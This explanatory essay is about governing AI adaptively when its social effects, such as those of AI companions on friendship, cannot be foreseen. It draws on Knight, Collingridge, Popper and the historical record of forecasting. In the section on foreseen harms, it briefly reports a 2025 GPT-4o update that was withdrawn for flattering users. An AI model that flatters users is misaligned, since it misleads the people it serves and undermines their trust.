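# Adaptive governance of AI when its long-run social effects cannot be foreseen

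## What deep uncertainty and adaptive governance mean

Adaptive governance means making rules with the expectation of changing them, and arranging from the start to gather the evidence and make the decisions that changes will need. Some American regulators have worked this way for decades, on air pollution and aircraft accidents among other things. The approach is attractive for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and governments have to decide now how people may use AI systems, while the effects of those systems on work, friendship, politics and knowledge may take decades to appear, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

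One open question is how twenty years of AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend, confidant or partner, will affect friendship. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people in 16 countries, about a third had had an AI companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adult internet users had significant emotional or social involvement with such bots.

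Studies of how AI companions affect their users cover short periods and have mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which users became less lonely than people who received no intervention, and felt more connected to their university. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of the companion service Character.AI, found that sustained use predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. That study surveyed 1,182 users but reached only 439 of them, just over a third, about a year later, and a year is a twentieth of the period in question. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that the effects also vary with age, patterns of use and how a person forms attachments.

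Longer and better studies would help but would not remove the difficulty. By 2046 the products will have changed many times. The meaning of the word "friend" may have changed too, in which case a survey question that uses the word will no longer measure what it did in 2026.

### Four ways of not knowing

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fire insurance. Many of AI's risks fit this definition. For example, a company that offers AI companions might use a filter to catch messages from users who are thinking of suicide. If the filter misses 2% of the messages it should catch in a large labelled test set, the company knows roughly what share it will miss next week, provided next week's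 messages resemble the test set.

Knight uses "uncertainty" for cases where no such group of instances exists. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a decision too unlike any other for past cases to give the odds. The first government to bar teenagers from companion apps would be in the same position. Its officials could list what teenagers might do (give the apps up, lie about their age, or move to a service abroad) but would have no earlier bans from which to work out how likely each response was.

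Knight argued that people in the manufacturer's position form an estimate and also judge how far to trust it. What they do depends on both, so a probability alone leaves out part of the decision. The manufacturer acts on some number anyway, and Knight conceded that for a single isolated choice it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. But how far to trust the estimate matters a good deal to anyone writing a rule. An official who says "60%" has little reason to plan a review if the figure rests on ten thousand stable cases, but strong reason to if it is a hunch. Knight also allowed that the boundary between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty is one of degree, since a loose enough idea of similarity will always supply some comparison, such as earlier age limits on other products.

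Deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's concept, which concerns a decision-maker who does not know the odds. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term where experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system relate to one another, what probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes.

The friendship question is deeply uncertain on both counts. A companion may be a safe place to practise, giving people confidence that carries over to their dealings with others, or it may use up hours that would have gone to friends. Researchers have some evidence for each effect, but according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the two strongest studies of substitution, a four-week trial and a twelve-month panel, had no comparison condition without AI. Even if everyone accepted a forecast that loneliness and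 time with friends would each fall by a third, some people would call that a success and others a disaster, and more data would not settle their disagreement.

*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* adds that decisions made over time interact with the system they are about. For example, a company adjusts its AI companion to users whose habits the companion has already changed, so what the company is trying to forecast keeps changing.

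Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel's *Deep Uncertainty* grades uncertainty by level. At the fourth level, people can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. At the fifth, they know only that they do not know what could happen.

That last level borders on unawareness, which means not having thought of an outcome at all. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* counts a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists deciding whether to build a factory did not consider global warming at all, even as an unlikely outcome. An AI example has to come from the past, because anyone who can name an outcome is already aware of it. Some writers now avoid dashes because they fear readers will think a chatbot wrote their prose. The effect is small, but a list of the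 social consequences of language models drawn up in 2015 probably would not have included it.

Can anyone plan for what they have not thought of? To a limited extent, yes. Steele and Stefánsson add to the list of foreseen events a "catch-all", which stands for whatever the decision-maker suspects she has missed. The expected value of an action is then

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ + p\*u\*

where each p is the probability of a foreseen event, each u is the value of the action if that event occurs, and the starred pair belongs to the catch-all. Take a company that gives 80% to its foreseen outcomes, worth 10 units on average, and 20% to something it has not foreseen, and that counts holding the product back as worth zero in every case. The foreseen part contributes 8 units. Release is therefore the better choice unless the company expects the unforeseen part to be worth less than −40.

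This shows how a cautious person can reasonably decline an action even if she prefers it on every outcome she can name, but it does not show where the −40 would come from. Steele and Stefánsson infer such attitudes from a person's choices, which describes her pessimism without justifying it, and they accept that the surprise could just as well be pleasant. So unawareness by itself is a poor argument for stopping a technology and a better one for expecting to learn. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) built a formal theory of choice for people who, like those writing rules for AI, anticipate discoveries they cannot yet imagine.

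### The loop

Under adaptive governance, people expect to keep learning and make that learning a routine with four steps. The first is to act, by releasing a product or adopting a rule. The second is to monitor what follows, the third is to judge what the evidence means for the rule, and the fourth is to revise the rule or keep it for stated reasons. The cycle then starts again. Who carries out each step depends on the kind of organization.

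| Step | AI company | Regulator | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Product managers release a system and set terms of use | Officials issue a standard or a licence | Members pass a statute |
| Monitoring | Research and safety staff study usage, complaints and surveys | Scientific staff and inspectors collect data | Agencies and auditors report to committees |
| Judging | Senior executives or a review board weigh the findings | Outside experts check the science, then officials weigh it | Committees question witnesses and examine the reports |
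| Revising | The chief executive or the board changes the product or the terms | The head of the agency amends the standard | Members vote to amend, renew or repeal |

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) report that the fullest working example they found in the United States was air pollution regulation. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to re-examine its health standards for common air pollutants every five years. Staff in the agency's research office draft a summary of the science on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks it. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new standard to the head of the agency.

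For airborne particles, Congress paid for more research than the EPA had requested, including a ten-year programme aimed at the coming reviews. The early standard dealt with visible smoke. When studies tied the harm more closely to small particles, the EPA turned to those under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5. The reviews changed the agency's understanding of the problem as well as the limit it set. They also ran late, and several began only after lawsuits and court orders.

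In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues judged to be genuine, the people who assess the evidence are somewhat separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. The table shows why an AI company may find this separation hard, since the executives who approved a release may also judge its results. However, McCray and colleagues suggest that firms may correct themselves more easily than governments because sales give them quick feedback. They cite the failure of "New Coke" in 1985, after which Coca-Cola committed to having the old drink back in shops within three months. But sales don't measure social effects, and an AI companion that displaced its users' friends might sell very well.

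### Neighbouring approaches

People often confuse adaptive governance with precaution. Bun (2023), in *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence*, describes precaution as preventive action that does not wait for complete evidence of harm, and recommends it to New Zealand's government alongside adaptive policymaking. The two are compatible because precaution concerns how strict a rule should be while evidence is thin, while adaptive governance concerns what happens to the rule afterwards. A permanent ban on AI companions for children would be precautionary but not adaptive, whereas a two-year ban would also be adaptive if studies were under way and a decision was due at the end.

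Leaving a technology alone until someone demonstrates harm also involves a later decision, so it can look adaptive. What it lacks is any provision for finding out. Nobody has to look for the harm, and nobody has to act on it. (Whether regulators do better to wait or to make rules early is a separate dispute with a long history.)

Ordinary risk management does include monitoring and correction, and for the suicide filter it may be all that a company needs. Its weakness is that it assumes the past is a guide to the future. May and Plummer (2011), in *Accommodating the Challenges of Climate Change Adaptation and Governance*, observe that risk management, a well-established tool for adapting to climate change, was challenged by the end of "stationarity", the condition in which old weather records describe future weather, and by the need to involve people in decisions. The filter's 2% error rate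 would likewise become unreliable if teenagers took up new slang for self-harm. A risk manager would then measure the error rate again. Under adaptive governance, people could also question whether the error rate was the right thing to measure.

### Two questions to ask of a revision

Planned adaptation also differs from merely changing one's mind. Governments and companies alter their rules all the time, often because a visible disaster or a political fight forces them to, or, as McCray and colleagues put it, because "reality bites back". A change is an ad hoc revision if the original rule did not provide for it. In planned adaptation, the rule-makers provide for revision when they make the rule, by setting an occasion for it, arranging for evidence and obliging someone to decide.

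Planned adaptation is rarer than official language suggests. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American federal initiatives for revisiting old rules and found planned adaptation in only five. Another six were promises of regular review, but the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. Some agencies had changed rules without studying how the old ones had worked. The highway safety agency, by contrast, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the studies to adjust those rules.

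These failures suggest two questions to ask about any revision. First, what did the rule-makers learn about the problem the rule was meant to address? Second, had they decided in advance when they would revise it? The second question guards against a less obvious abuse. A body that can choose when to look at the evidence can wait until the evidence suits it, much as a researcher can stop an experiment as soon as the results look favorable.

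A hypothetical company limits users under 18 to an hour a day with its AI companion, hoping they will see more of their friends. It promises a review after twelve months, pays a university team to survey these users and a comparison group whose limit starts a year later, and names its safety director as the person who must decide and publish the reasons. At twelve months, the survey shows that teenagers under the limit see their friends no more than the others do, because most of them move to a rival app when the hour is up. The director drops the limit and tries something else. The answer to both questions is good, and this is planned adaptation.

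Suppose instead that the company drops the limit in the fifth month because new subscriptions have fallen. It has learned about its sales but not about friendship, and it chose the timing itself instead of waiting for the promised review. Or suppose that the directors hold the twelve-month meeting on the promised day, but nobody has commissioned the survey, so they renew the limit in ten minutes without having learned anything.

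In a harder version of the case, the limit cuts off a fifteen-year-old in the middle of a conversation about self-harm. The company hears of it in the fifth month and exempts such conversations the same week. This revision is ad hoc because no review was due, but the company had learned something important and was plainly right to act on it. A "no" to the second question is therefore a reason to examine a change more closely, not to reject it. Under unawareness, some revisions will have to be ad hoc, since nobody can schedule a review for a problem they haven't imagined.

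Rule-makers can still prepare for surprises in a general way. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, does not know when the next crash will come or what will cause it, but it keeps teams ready to go and find out. McCray and colleagues count this as planned adaptation, with an event as the occasion in place of a date. The companion company could have done something similar by promising to investigate every serious complaint within a week. (A measurable threshold, or trigger, can serve as the occasion too.)

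Good answers to both questions do not guarantee a wise revision. The safety director could hold the review on time, read a sound survey and still face the disagreement about values that makes the problem deeply uncertain. Two directors who read the same survey might disagree about how to weigh a teenager's comfort late at night against an afternoon with friends.

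## Why no small team can foresee a technology's effects

A company's staff could spend a year listing what AI companions might do to friendship and still miss things. Steele and Stefánsson's catch-all allows for such omissions, but it does not explain why they would occur or whether they would matter. An older argument, with roots in economics, sociology and philosophy, is meant to answer both questions.

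1. A technology's effects depend on what people do with it, and most of those people are not its makers.
2. The knowledge needed to predict what they will do lies scattered among them.
3. People react to the technology, to the rules about it and to forecasts of its effects.
4. Some effects fall under headings that nobody has yet conceived.
5. The members of a small team share a background and incentives, so they tend to overlook the same things.

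People draw two conclusions from these premises: a weak one, that a small team cannot foresee every effect of a technology, and a strong one, that it cannot foresee the effects that matter most. Only the strong conclusion would give a government much reason to distrust its planners, and it is far harder to establish.

### The case for each premise

The early telephone shows how little control inventors have over how people use their inventions. Alexander Graham Bell impressed the judges at Philadelphia's centennial exhibition in 1876 by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy over the telephone. *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (American Heritage, 2026) recounts that many people expected the invention to bring news and performances to an audience. An entrepreneur in Hungary set up such a service in 1893, and it eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers, but radio later made the idea obsolete. Meanwhile,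 people had started using the telephone to chat. In *America Calling*, the sociologist Claude Fischer describes how keenly women used the telephone, and how the industry vigorously discouraged them before it began promoting the habit.

The second premise comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could run an economy well, because the relevant facts are scattered among many people who each know only some of them. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Much of this knowledge is too local and short-lived to go into statistics. Hayek was writing about coordination, which prices can achieve without anyone predicting anything. Applying his argument to foresight requires the further claim that a planner who cannot collect what people know now cannot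 work out what they will choose next. For example, a fifteen-year-old knows that her friends stop answering messages at ten and that she lies awake until midnight. Those two facts would help a great deal in predicting how she will use an AI companion, but the company that makes it doesn't know them.

The premise is weaker for AI companies than it was for planners in 1945, because the companies have records of an enormous number of conversations. But these records begin only after release, so they help a company notice effects more than foresee them. The records also leave out what happens away from the screen, such as a user no longer calling a friend.

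The sociologist Robert Merton listed five causes of unforeseen effects in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). People lack knowledge, sometimes because getting it would take more time or effort than it seems worth. They make mistakes, often by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want an immediate result so badly that they ignore later ones. They may hold values that demand an action regardless of its consequences. Finally, people's reactions to a public prediction can change the situation it describes. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate while workers grew poorer. The forecast encouraged workers to organize, which slowed the trend Marx had predicted.

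The psychologist Steven Sherman produced a small version of this effect in 1980. When a caller asked people to spend an afternoon collecting for a cancer charity, about 4% agreed. Sherman asked another group to predict whether they would agree to such a request, and nearly half said they would. When the real request came, about 31% agreed. The group's forecast was too high, but making it had brought their behaviour much closer to what they predicted.

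Firms also react to rules. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that when a law sorts AI systems into risk categories, companies design products to fit the favourable categories, and harm moves to places where fewer people are looking. Paz reasons from general features of complex systems, in which many parties adapt to one another. The claim is hard to refute in this general form, because a critic of the law can answer any fall in measured harm by saying that the harm has moved elsewhere. Researchers can test the claim once someone specifies where the harm would go. In the earlier example of a one-hour limit on AI companions, they could count the teenagers who moved to a rival app.

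LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues add in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that some harms are spread too thinly to show up in any one person. A single political post promoted by an algorithm does its reader no serious damage, and the consequences are visible only across a whole society. A team that tests a product on individual users would therefore find nothing wrong. Some outcomes in complex systems are still predictable. Anyone who knows a city can say which roads will be full at eight tomorrow morning, even though nobody can say which drivers will be stuck on them.

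The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for the fourth premise in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Popper applied this to calculating machines as well as to human scientists. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a Stone Age person who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, the person has to describe a wheel, which already amounts to inventing it.

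Popper's argument concerns only the content of a discovery, and people can often foresee what a discovery will let them do. In 1878 the reporter Kate Field predicted that two people hundreds of miles apart would one day see each other as they talked, according to a history of telephone predictions from Elon University. She did not need to know how a camera would work to predict this. However, people cannot foresee an effect that they lack the concepts to describe.

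Sir William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, illustrates the fifth premise. Elon University records that in 1878 he explained that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. A committee of Victorian gentlemen with servants would probably have agreed with him, and so would not have corrected his mistake. Incentives can also limit foresight, as in Merton's case of people too eager for an immediate result to consider its other consequences. An AI company's launch team has a deadline to meet, and its members will rarely be promoted for finding a reason to delay.

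### What each conclusion requires

The weak conclusion follows from the fourth premise alone. If even one effect belongs to a category nobody has conceived of, nobody can list it. This is true of a team of any size, even the whole human race. The weak conclusion is very secure, but it is also close to trivial. Nobody can foresee every effect of a new bus route either, and cities open bus routes without much concern.

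The strong conclusion also requires that the effects a team misses include the important ones. One reason to think they will is that large social effects usually take years and millions of users to develop, so a forecaster has to predict a long chain of choices and reactions correctly. Suppose a forecast depends on five guesses, each with an 80% chance of being correct if the earlier ones were. The chance that all five are correct is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

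There are also reasons to doubt this claim. More people look out for large effects than for small ones. Some large effects depend on a single steady trend, such as the falling price of computing, so predicting them doesn't take a long chain of guesses.

The claim that a small team cannot foresee the effects that matter most is also ambiguous. It could mean that the team never lists those effects, or that it lists them but cannot tell them apart from the less important ones. Old forecasts can help show which is closer to the truth.

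### What people expected of the telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and a group at MIT compared what people expected of the telephone between 1876 and the Second World War with what had happened since. Pool published the results in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983).

Many early predictions about the telephone look impressive now. According to Elon University's summary, people said it would take business from the post, let people move out of cities, reduce loneliness and cause the art of writing to decline. But they also said it would bring world peace. John J. Carty, an AT&T engineer, thought a world telephone system would require everyone to share a language and so unite them in one brotherhood. Some people expected the telephone to help the police, and some expected it to help criminals.

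Such a collection is hard to score meaningfully, because when it contains both a prediction and its opposite, one is likely to come true whatever happens, and sometimes both do. Pool observed that the telephone had opposite effects almost everywhere he looked. For example, it invaded people's privacy by ringing and protected it by letting them do business without leaving home.

Someone with the complete list of predictions about the telephone in 1900 would have known many of its large effects, but would have had no way to tell them from the predictions that failed. This counts against the strong conclusion if it means that important effects never make the list. It supports the more modest reading that a team cannot tell in advance which entries on its list will matter.

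The best forecasts of the telephone's effects came from a small team with a shared interest, which counts against the fifth premise. In 1878, when a telephone line typically joined just two places, Bell wrote to investors describing wires that would run to houses, shops and factories like gas and water pipes, meet at a central office and eventually link cities. Bell had to consider what customers would pay for as well as what the equipment could do, and Pool's group thought this combination of market analysis and engineering was typical of the good forecasts. The idea that telephones would defeat crime came mainly from journalists and reformers. The system's developers and experts in law enforcement did not share it.

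However, Bell's letter was a business plan, and his associates spent the following decades carrying it out. They were forecasting their own actions, which is easier than forecasting other people's. The same industry was worse at predicting how customers would use the network, and tried to stop them from chatting on it.

Forecasts of a technology's effects are hard to judge even in hindsight. "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction," Pool wrote, in a passage that American Heritage quotes. Historians still cannot say exactly how much the telephone contributed to suburbs or to lasting friendships, so nobody has a settled list of its most important effects to check the forecasts against. Famous failed forecasts are also a biased sample, because people like to repeat them. In the best-known story, a Western Union committee dismissed the telephone as hardly more than a toy, but Elon University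 warns that this may be apocryphal.

### Forecasts by the hundred

Larger collections of forecasts avoid some of these problems. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Expertise in the particular subject made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise made little if any. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the share of the forecasts Wise studied that proved right ranged across 18 fields from 18% for housing to 78% in the best field.

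In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations they thought likely by 2000. About 45% arrived in time. Kahn and Wiener appear to have expected 90% to 95%, though Open Philanthropy cautions that many items were vague and that it is not entirely clear how far the two men meant them as forecasts. About 80% of the items on computers and communication were right. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, attributes this to steady trends, already visible in 1967, toward more capable and cheaper machines.

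*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though the data did not explain why. This is encouraging for anyone who forecasts what AI systems will be able to do, but these were mostly forecasts of inventions and their dates, not their social effects. Someone in 1967 could have extrapolated a trend to predict that homes would one day have computers, but not that teenagers would confide in them. Earlier analyses reported by Mullins also found that technology forecasts were less accurate when they looked more than ten years ahead.

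A small team can sometimes foresee an important effect of a technology. In a 1982 report on home information services, the team expected Americans to work and shop from home through a screen. Its members wrongly assumed that people would use teletext and videotex, which carried pages of text to a television or a special terminal. Both systems flopped, but Pew Research Center was impressed by how much else the team got right. It had foreseen large social effects about sixteen years ahead. Still, such successes are too irregular in these records for anyone to rely on, especially when the forecast is about society.

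### One AI effect foreseen and one missed

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, listed writing fraudulent academic essays among the possible misuses of systems that write fluently. ChatGPT came out two and a half years later, and students were soon handing in its work as their own.

The list did not include effects on students who did not cheat. Teachers began to use software meant to detect machine-written text. Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that such detectors had wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. Some honest students now keep old drafts or record their screens while they write, so they can prove the work is theirs. To predict this in 2020, a forecaster would have needed to foresee four steps that look obvious now: the cheating, the teachers' response, the software's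 faults and the students' response to the teachers. Predicting the cheating required only the first step, which may be why OpenAI's researchers got it right.

### Foreseen and ignored

Some critics think this argument excuses companies too easily, because people foresaw many of the worst harms and others chose to ignore the warnings. In 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned that lead from petrol would poison the public so gradually that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before people recognized the danger. There are smaller cases in AI, such as the 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released although some testers had felt that something was off, and then withdrew because it flattered users.

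The objection is sound, and "nobody could have known" is a poor defence when somebody did know and said so. Merton's list already allows for this, since it includes people who have enough information but are too eager for a result to look at the consequences. This does not mean governments should heed every warning. A new technology always attracts many, and some contradict others, as they did with the telephone. Henderson's warning stood out for its evidence, since workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning the year before. A regulator can ask whether a warning describes a known mechanism and whether early cases have already turned up. These questions will not catch every problem, but answering them does not require predicting the future.

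### Better forecasters and bigger groups

Pooling many people's judgments improves forecasts. In a tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, volunteers spent four years answering nearly 500 questions about world events. The best of them, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, were about 30% more accurate than government experts with access to classified information, according to a newspaper column reposted by Shareholder Forum (2015). The full pool of amateurs also beat the experts.

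AI systems have been catching up with superforecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters still outperformed the best language model on its ForecastBench test, but on the trend at the time, models would match them in about late 2026. Nothing in the five premises implies that models will stop improving at that level.

Tournament forecasters showed their skill on events that somebody had already thought of and defined exactly, with a set date on which everyone would learn the answer. One question was whether the gold price would exceed $1,850 on 30 September 2011, and another was whether Tunisia's president would go into exile within a month. A question about friendship in 2046 has no agreed measure, and the answer will come too late to help pick the better forecasters. To forecast how many honest students would make screen recordings, somebody would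 first have had to think of the question.

AI can also help write the questions. A system that has read millions of complaints and diaries might suggest possibilities that a product team would never think of, which would ease the problems of scattered knowledge and shared background. But someone would still have to decide which entries on the longer list deserved attention. The people whose behaviour the team is trying to predict would also have better AI, and would be using it to change what they do.

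People also tend to forget how often good forecasts can be wrong. In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls Pool's example of an analyst who gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The analyst should predict the third but expect to be wrong, since the other two have a combined probability of 0.6. Pool belonged to a generation of social scientists who thought that ideology was giving way to evidence. Etheredge notes that the return of ideological politicians such as Ronald Reagan took them completely by surprise.

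That was a failure by a whole profession, so the problem is not limited to small teams. Large groups have some advantage because they know more between them and have more varied interests, so the premises about scattered knowledge and shared background apply less to them. The other premises apply fully to large groups too. A million people cannot list an effect that none of them has a concept for, and if they publish a forecast, others will react to it. A government that replaced its expert committee with a large public consultation would probably get a better list of possible effects, but it would still need to monitor the technology's actual effects.

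### Cluelessness

The effects discussed so far could all be observed eventually. Philosophers have a more radical worry, that the consequences nobody will ever trace may far outweigh the ones people can see. They call this problem cluelessness.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman on a whim. Adolf Hitler is one of her distant descendants. Ordinary acts have similarly far-reaching effects because they change who meets whom and when couples conceive, and therefore which people exist for the rest of history. Lenman argues that the foreseeable consequences of an act are a tiny part of the total, so the instruction to bring about the best outcome gives people almost no guidance.

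Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), thinks that cases like the bandit's are less troubling than they look. The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would lead to a tyrant than that killing her would. The unknown consequences of the two choices cancel out in expectation, so he could decide by those he foresaw, which clearly favoured mercy. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

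Complex cluelessness, which is harder to escape, arises when there are specific reasons to expect large long-run effects in each direction and no principled way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that saves children's lives and may thereby change the size of the future population. There are serious arguments both that this change would be good and that it would be bad, and a donor cannot treat them as cancelling out just because she cannot decide between them.

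AI companions seem to be a case of the complex kind, since they may give people practice for friendship or replace it. Suppose that releasing one brings a benefit of 1 unit now, followed by a long-run gain of 10 if it strengthens friendship and a loss of 10 if it weakens it. If p is the probability that it strengthens friendship, the expected value of release is

1 + 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 9

Release is worthwhile only if p is above 0.45. But suppose the evidence is consistent with any p from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected value of release then lies between −3 and +5, so the calculation does not settle whether to release.

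Revising a policy as evidence comes in sometimes works. If a two-year trial narrowed the range to between 0.3 and 0.4, the expected value would be negative throughout, and the company should withdraw the product. But the trial might also leave the range unchanged, because researchers may learn little about the next twenty years from two years of data. The trial could even widen the range. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993) that a range of probabilities can widen whatever the new evidence turns out to be.

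Revising a policy also cannot address the consequences that worried Lenman. Starting a trial and ending it both alter who meets whom, and no monitoring programme will cover the people who exist in 2300 as a result. Lenman responds by denying that people should judge actions by their total consequences. A regulator could do the same, and accept responsibility only for effects that officials can reasonably foresee or discover in time to act. Most public bodies already work this way. Anyone who thinks the distant future counts in full will object that the regulator is ignoring most of the consequences.

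## The Collingridge dilemma

A government that cannot foresee a technology's effects can wait to see them, but by then millions of people may use the technology, which often makes it hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). At first, he wrote, people can control a technology but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), argue that writers on technology policy often cite the dilemma but seldom engage closely with the rest of Collingridge's work, which includes a remedy.

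Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted what cars would do to the air or to social life. Today the effects are plain, but people have arranged their homes, jobs and shopping around driving.

The dilemma is about timing. Suppose that an AI companion damages its users' friendships, that researchers need six years to show this, and that after four years too many people depend on the product for anyone to change it easily. A regulator then never knows about the damage while the product is still easy to change. The regulator would have a year to act if researchers could show the damage in three years, or two years if something delayed the dependence until the eighth year. Collingridge thought that most people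 who tried to escape the dilemma were trying to learn sooner by improving their forecasts. He considered that hopeless for a new technology and concentrated on keeping the technology easy to change.

### How a technology becomes hard to change

A technology becomes entrenched in several ways at once. Firms buy equipment that has no other use, customers build habits and skills around the technology, and other companies design their products to work with it. People whose income depends on the technology organize to defend it. *Entrapment in large technology systems* adds that nobody will invest in a large system without contracts and political promises, and that these commitments can keep an inferior technology in use long after people should have abandoned it.

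Collingridge studied entrenchment through the case of lead in petrol. In the 1920s oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to prevent "knock", the uncontrolled explosion of fuel in an engine's cylinders. Engines that compress their fuel more are more powerful and efficient, but also more likely to knock. With lead in the fuel, carmakers could raise compression, and refiners invested in plants that relied on lead to make petrol good enough for the new engines. After that, neither industry could easily give up lead on its own. A refiner that left it out would have needed more crude oil and more processing to make fuel that existing cars could use, and a carmaker that designed engines for poorer fuel would have sold slower cars that used more fuel.

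The science of lead's health effects became entrenched too. For decades the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, whose research was funded by the additive's makers. Kehoe held that lead harmed people only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. City dwellers in Britain typically had 10 to 25, which was safe by this standard. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the natural level was as low as 0.2, which would mean that city dwellers had 50 to 125 times the natural level. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge saw Kehoe's dominance as an example of a general problem, in which a few experts control a field and their errors go unchallenged.

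In *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised, McEvoy (1979) still found the evidence on everyday exposure inconclusive, 54 years after Yandell Henderson had warned of gradual poisoning. The dilemma assumes that a technology's effects are at least known by the time it is hard to change, which was too optimistic in the case of lead.

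Entrenchment delayed the end of leaded petrol by decades but did not prevent it. In 1975 American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants. Lead ruins the converters, so the new cars needed unleaded fuel. Britain ended general sales of leaded petrol at the end of 1999, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021.

### Choosing what is easy to correct

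Collingridge assumed that people will make mistakes, so his remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. As Croy reports the definition, a decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo that damage quickly and at little expense. Collingridge also recommended systems that are cheap to control and still perform tolerably when someone has chosen wrongly, and he advised keeping several technical options open to avoid depending on one.

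Nuclear power fails these tests. A nuclear station takes many years to build and comes only in very large units. Its owners spend most of the money before it produces anything, and it needs a specialized industry to supply its fuel. If a country finds halfway through construction that it needs less electricity than expected, it has few ways to adjust. A utility that builds small stations one at a time loses some economies of scale but can stop building if demand falls short.

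Such a mistake can also go unnoticed. Suppose planners forecast that demand for electricity will grow by 5% a year and build enough stations to meet it, when demand would otherwise have grown by 2%. The utility now has spare power, so it promotes electric heating. Customers install it, and demand grows by 4.5%. The forecast looks nearly right, and the planners use it again. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle".

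However, planners may not want a technology that is easy to change. Large centralized power stations suited governments that wanted control of energy, and nuclear engineers could expect decades of work from them. Telling either group that the technology was inflexible would not necessarily have deterred them.

Croy makes a different objection, that corrigibility costs money and nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes that flexibility guards against might turn out to be rare or trivial. Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility by examining the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. This is true of a power station's construction time, for example. But as Croy points out, such an examination shows only which system is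 more flexible, not whether the flexibility is worth the money.

Croy is right that the choice requires some prediction, but it may not require much. Suppose the flexible system costs 5 units more than the rigid one, and that correcting a serious mistake would cost 10 units with the flexible system and 60 with the rigid one. If p is the probability of a serious mistake, the flexible system is the better choice when

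50p > 5

or when p is above 10%. The planner needs rough figures for the costs, but doesn't have to know what the mistake will be. Croy's own proposal is more modest than Collingridge's: while people know little about a technology, they should develop several versions of it and make sure that some are easy to correct.

### Small steps

The remedy has roots in the philosophy of Karl Popper, who opposed redesigning a whole society from a blueprint. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he favoured "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers change one institution at a time to solve a specific problem, such as unemployment, and then adjust it based on the results. Reformers who change many institutions at once cannot tell which change caused which effect, so they learn little from their mistakes.

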